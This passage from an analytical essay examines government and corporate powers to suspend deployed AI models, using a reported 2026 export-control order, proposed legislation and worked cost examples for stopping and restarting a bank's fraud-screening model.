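The government has already forced one withdrawal without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners, against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article published by the British industry group NEPIC, reports that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United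 States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't separate these users from the rest, every customer lost both models, in some cases until 1 July.

The order followed a security weakness, not a rise in errors at any bank or hospital. A firm that depends on a model can therefore lose access to it even when it is working properly. Suppose the bank's fraud screening had run on one of the two models, with only the fixed rules as a fallback. The rules cost $360,000 a day more than a working model, so 19 days would have cost the bank an extra $6.84 million. If the bank had already tested a second supplier whose model cost $30,000 a day more than the first, the extra cost would have been $570,000.

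A second supplier is a weaker fallback when a whole sector needs it at once. If the suspended supplier serves 40% of a sector's demand and all of its customers move to the others, the others' workload rises by two thirds, and they may not have enough computing power to handle it. Each bank's plan could look adequate on its own and still fail, so a regulator should check how many firms plan to use the same supplier.

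Contracts give customers little protection. Anthropic's standard terms, which NEPIC quotes, let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the resulting losses. Hosting the model in Britain wouldn't help, because the provider could still turn it off from abroad. NEPIC suggests using older models where they are good enough, since governments are less likely to restrict them. It also suggests checking whether business-interruption insurance covers a suspension.

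### The case for state power and against it

The main argument for letting a government order a stop is that a provider bears only part of the harm. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, patients suffer much of the harm, while the provider starts losing revenue as soon as it shuts the model down. A government may also have intelligence that it can't share. Without a law written for the purpose, officials use whatever law they have. An export order, for example, could only bar foreigners from using the models. A better-designed power could have restricted the dangerous capability for everyone and left the rest available.

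A wrong decision about a stop does more harm when more firms depend on the model. Suppose a stop would cost 1,000 firms $360,000 each per day. Officials see a 5% chance that criminals will use a weakness in the model to cause $20 billion of damage before the provider fixes it, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A stop is worthwhile if the fix takes two days and the firms lose $720 million, but not if it takes 19 days and they lose $6.84 billion. Officials need estimates of the repair time and the firms' losses, and they are unlikely to have either when they sign the order.

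Lawmakers also have to decide whether to allow a shutdown before any harm occurs. H.R. 9917 requires an incident to have happened first. A British MP has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow earlier action. According to NEPIC, ministers could shut down an AI system or a data centre if they had reasonable grounds to think that someone had compromised it and that it would probably endanger lives or disrupt essential infrastructure on a large scale. This could prevent a disaster, but it depends on a prediction that outsiders can't easily check.

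That makes abuse harder to detect. A government could use a security order to punish a company it dislikes or to favour a domestic rival, and the June order came without a published finding that anyone could test. NEPIC reports that US technology companies want objective and transparent rules that are less exposed to political pressure than export controls. H.R. 9917 would partly meet this demand by requiring the department to report each order and its reasons to Congress. But the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from disclosure, so customers might never learn why they lost a service.

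Under the bill, the model's supplier would first appeal to the department that issued the order. It could petition within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer. If the department did not answer, the petition would count as refused. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The supplier could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The bill gives no right of appeal to a bank or hospital that depends on the model, although either may lose more than the supplier does.

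The bill also doesn't mention compensation. There is good reason not to pay a company to stop a dangerous product, and officials who feared a large payout might hesitate in a real emergency. But if nobody compensates the firms that depend on the system, the government has little financial reason to end a mistaken order quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to compensate those firms, but not the provider, when a court finds that an order had no adequate basis or lasted longer than necessary. An order should also expire after a few days unless officials justify it again to an independent judge.

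### What a restart requires

H.R. 9917 has no clause on lifting an order, and Article 26 doesn't state what ends a suspension. Article 20 comes closest, because it requires the provider to investigate the cause of a risk and, if the system breaks the Act, to correct it or take it out of use. Whoever orders a stop should therefore write down at the time what would end it. For the bank's fraud model, the conditions might be these:

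1. Engineers find the cause. If they can't, the bank can replace the model or keep it away from the affected payments.
2. They test the fix on data from the faulty period and from a normal one, because a repair can break something that used to work.
3. Staff review a random sample of past decisions. Errors that began before the supposed cause point to a second fault. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a loan that goes wrong after a year.
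4. The model returns to a random 1% of foreign payments, or 2,000 a day. A working model would wrongly block about 2 of them and the faulty one about 102, so a failed repair would become obvious within a day and affect about 100 customers instead of 10,000.
5. For a month after the full return, staff follow up 10% of foreign payments instead of the usual 1%.

The limited return to automated operation in step 4 works for frequent errors. A hospital can't test a fix for lethal doses by counting how many still occur, so it has to reproduce the original failure, show that the fix prevents it, and add a fixed maximum dose that the model can't exceed.

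The person who gains most from the model's return shouldn't approve it alone. The bank could require both the executive who owns the model and a risk manager with no revenue target to sign off. When an authority has ordered the stop, it also has to approve the restart, as California's regulator required of Cruise.

### Why a restart needs stronger evidence

The bank's own costs are a reason to demand more confidence before a restart than before a stop. Running the model costs $130,000 a day if it is sound and $280,000 if it is faulty. Using the rules for foreign payments instead costs $166,000 a day in either case. If *q* is the chance of a fault, running the model costs an expected $130,000 + $150,000*q* a day, which is more than the rules cost when *q* exceeds 24%. Even if switching were free, the bank should therefore stop the model when it thinks a fault is more than 24% likely, and restart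 it only when it is more than 76% confident in the repair.

Switching costs widen the gap. Suppose that moving foreign payments to the rules and back costs $20,000, and that the bank will know the truth after one day. It should stop the model if

$$\$150{,}000\,q>\$36{,}000+\$20{,}000,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q>37\%.$$

Once the payments are on the rules, the bank will pay for the return journey whenever it restarts. An early restart adds another $20,000 only if the repair has failed and the payments have to move again. The bank should restart if

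$$(\$150{,}000+\$20{,}000)\,q<\$36{,}000,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q<21\%.$$

A 37% chance of a fault therefore justifies a stop, but the bank needs to be 79% confident in the repair before it restarts the model, or 92% if another switch would cost $300,000. The original approval tests missed the fault, so passing them again is weak evidence that the repair worked.

### When waiting does harm

A strict restart requirement does harm when the fallback is much worse than the model. Suppose the bank moved all its payments to the fallback rules because of a 5% daily chance of a $10 million attack, and an investigation has cut that chance to 1% without explaining the odd pattern that triggered the switch. Running the model now has an expected cost of $130,000 + $100,000 = $230,000 a day, against $490,000 for the rules. Waiting two more weeks to find the cause would add $3.64 million in expected costs.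 In a hospital, a similar delay could lead to deaths if the alerts it has switched off were catching patients whom staff would miss.

A strict restart rule can also delay the stop itself. An analyst who knows that a one-hour pause will lead to a month of meetings will hesitate to order it. The bank can avoid this by letting a short precautionary pause end automatically unless someone finds evidence of a fault, and by requiring the full set of restart conditions only after a fault is confirmed. A longer stop should have a review date, when anyone who wants to keep the model off must show that the fallback is still doing less harm than the model would.
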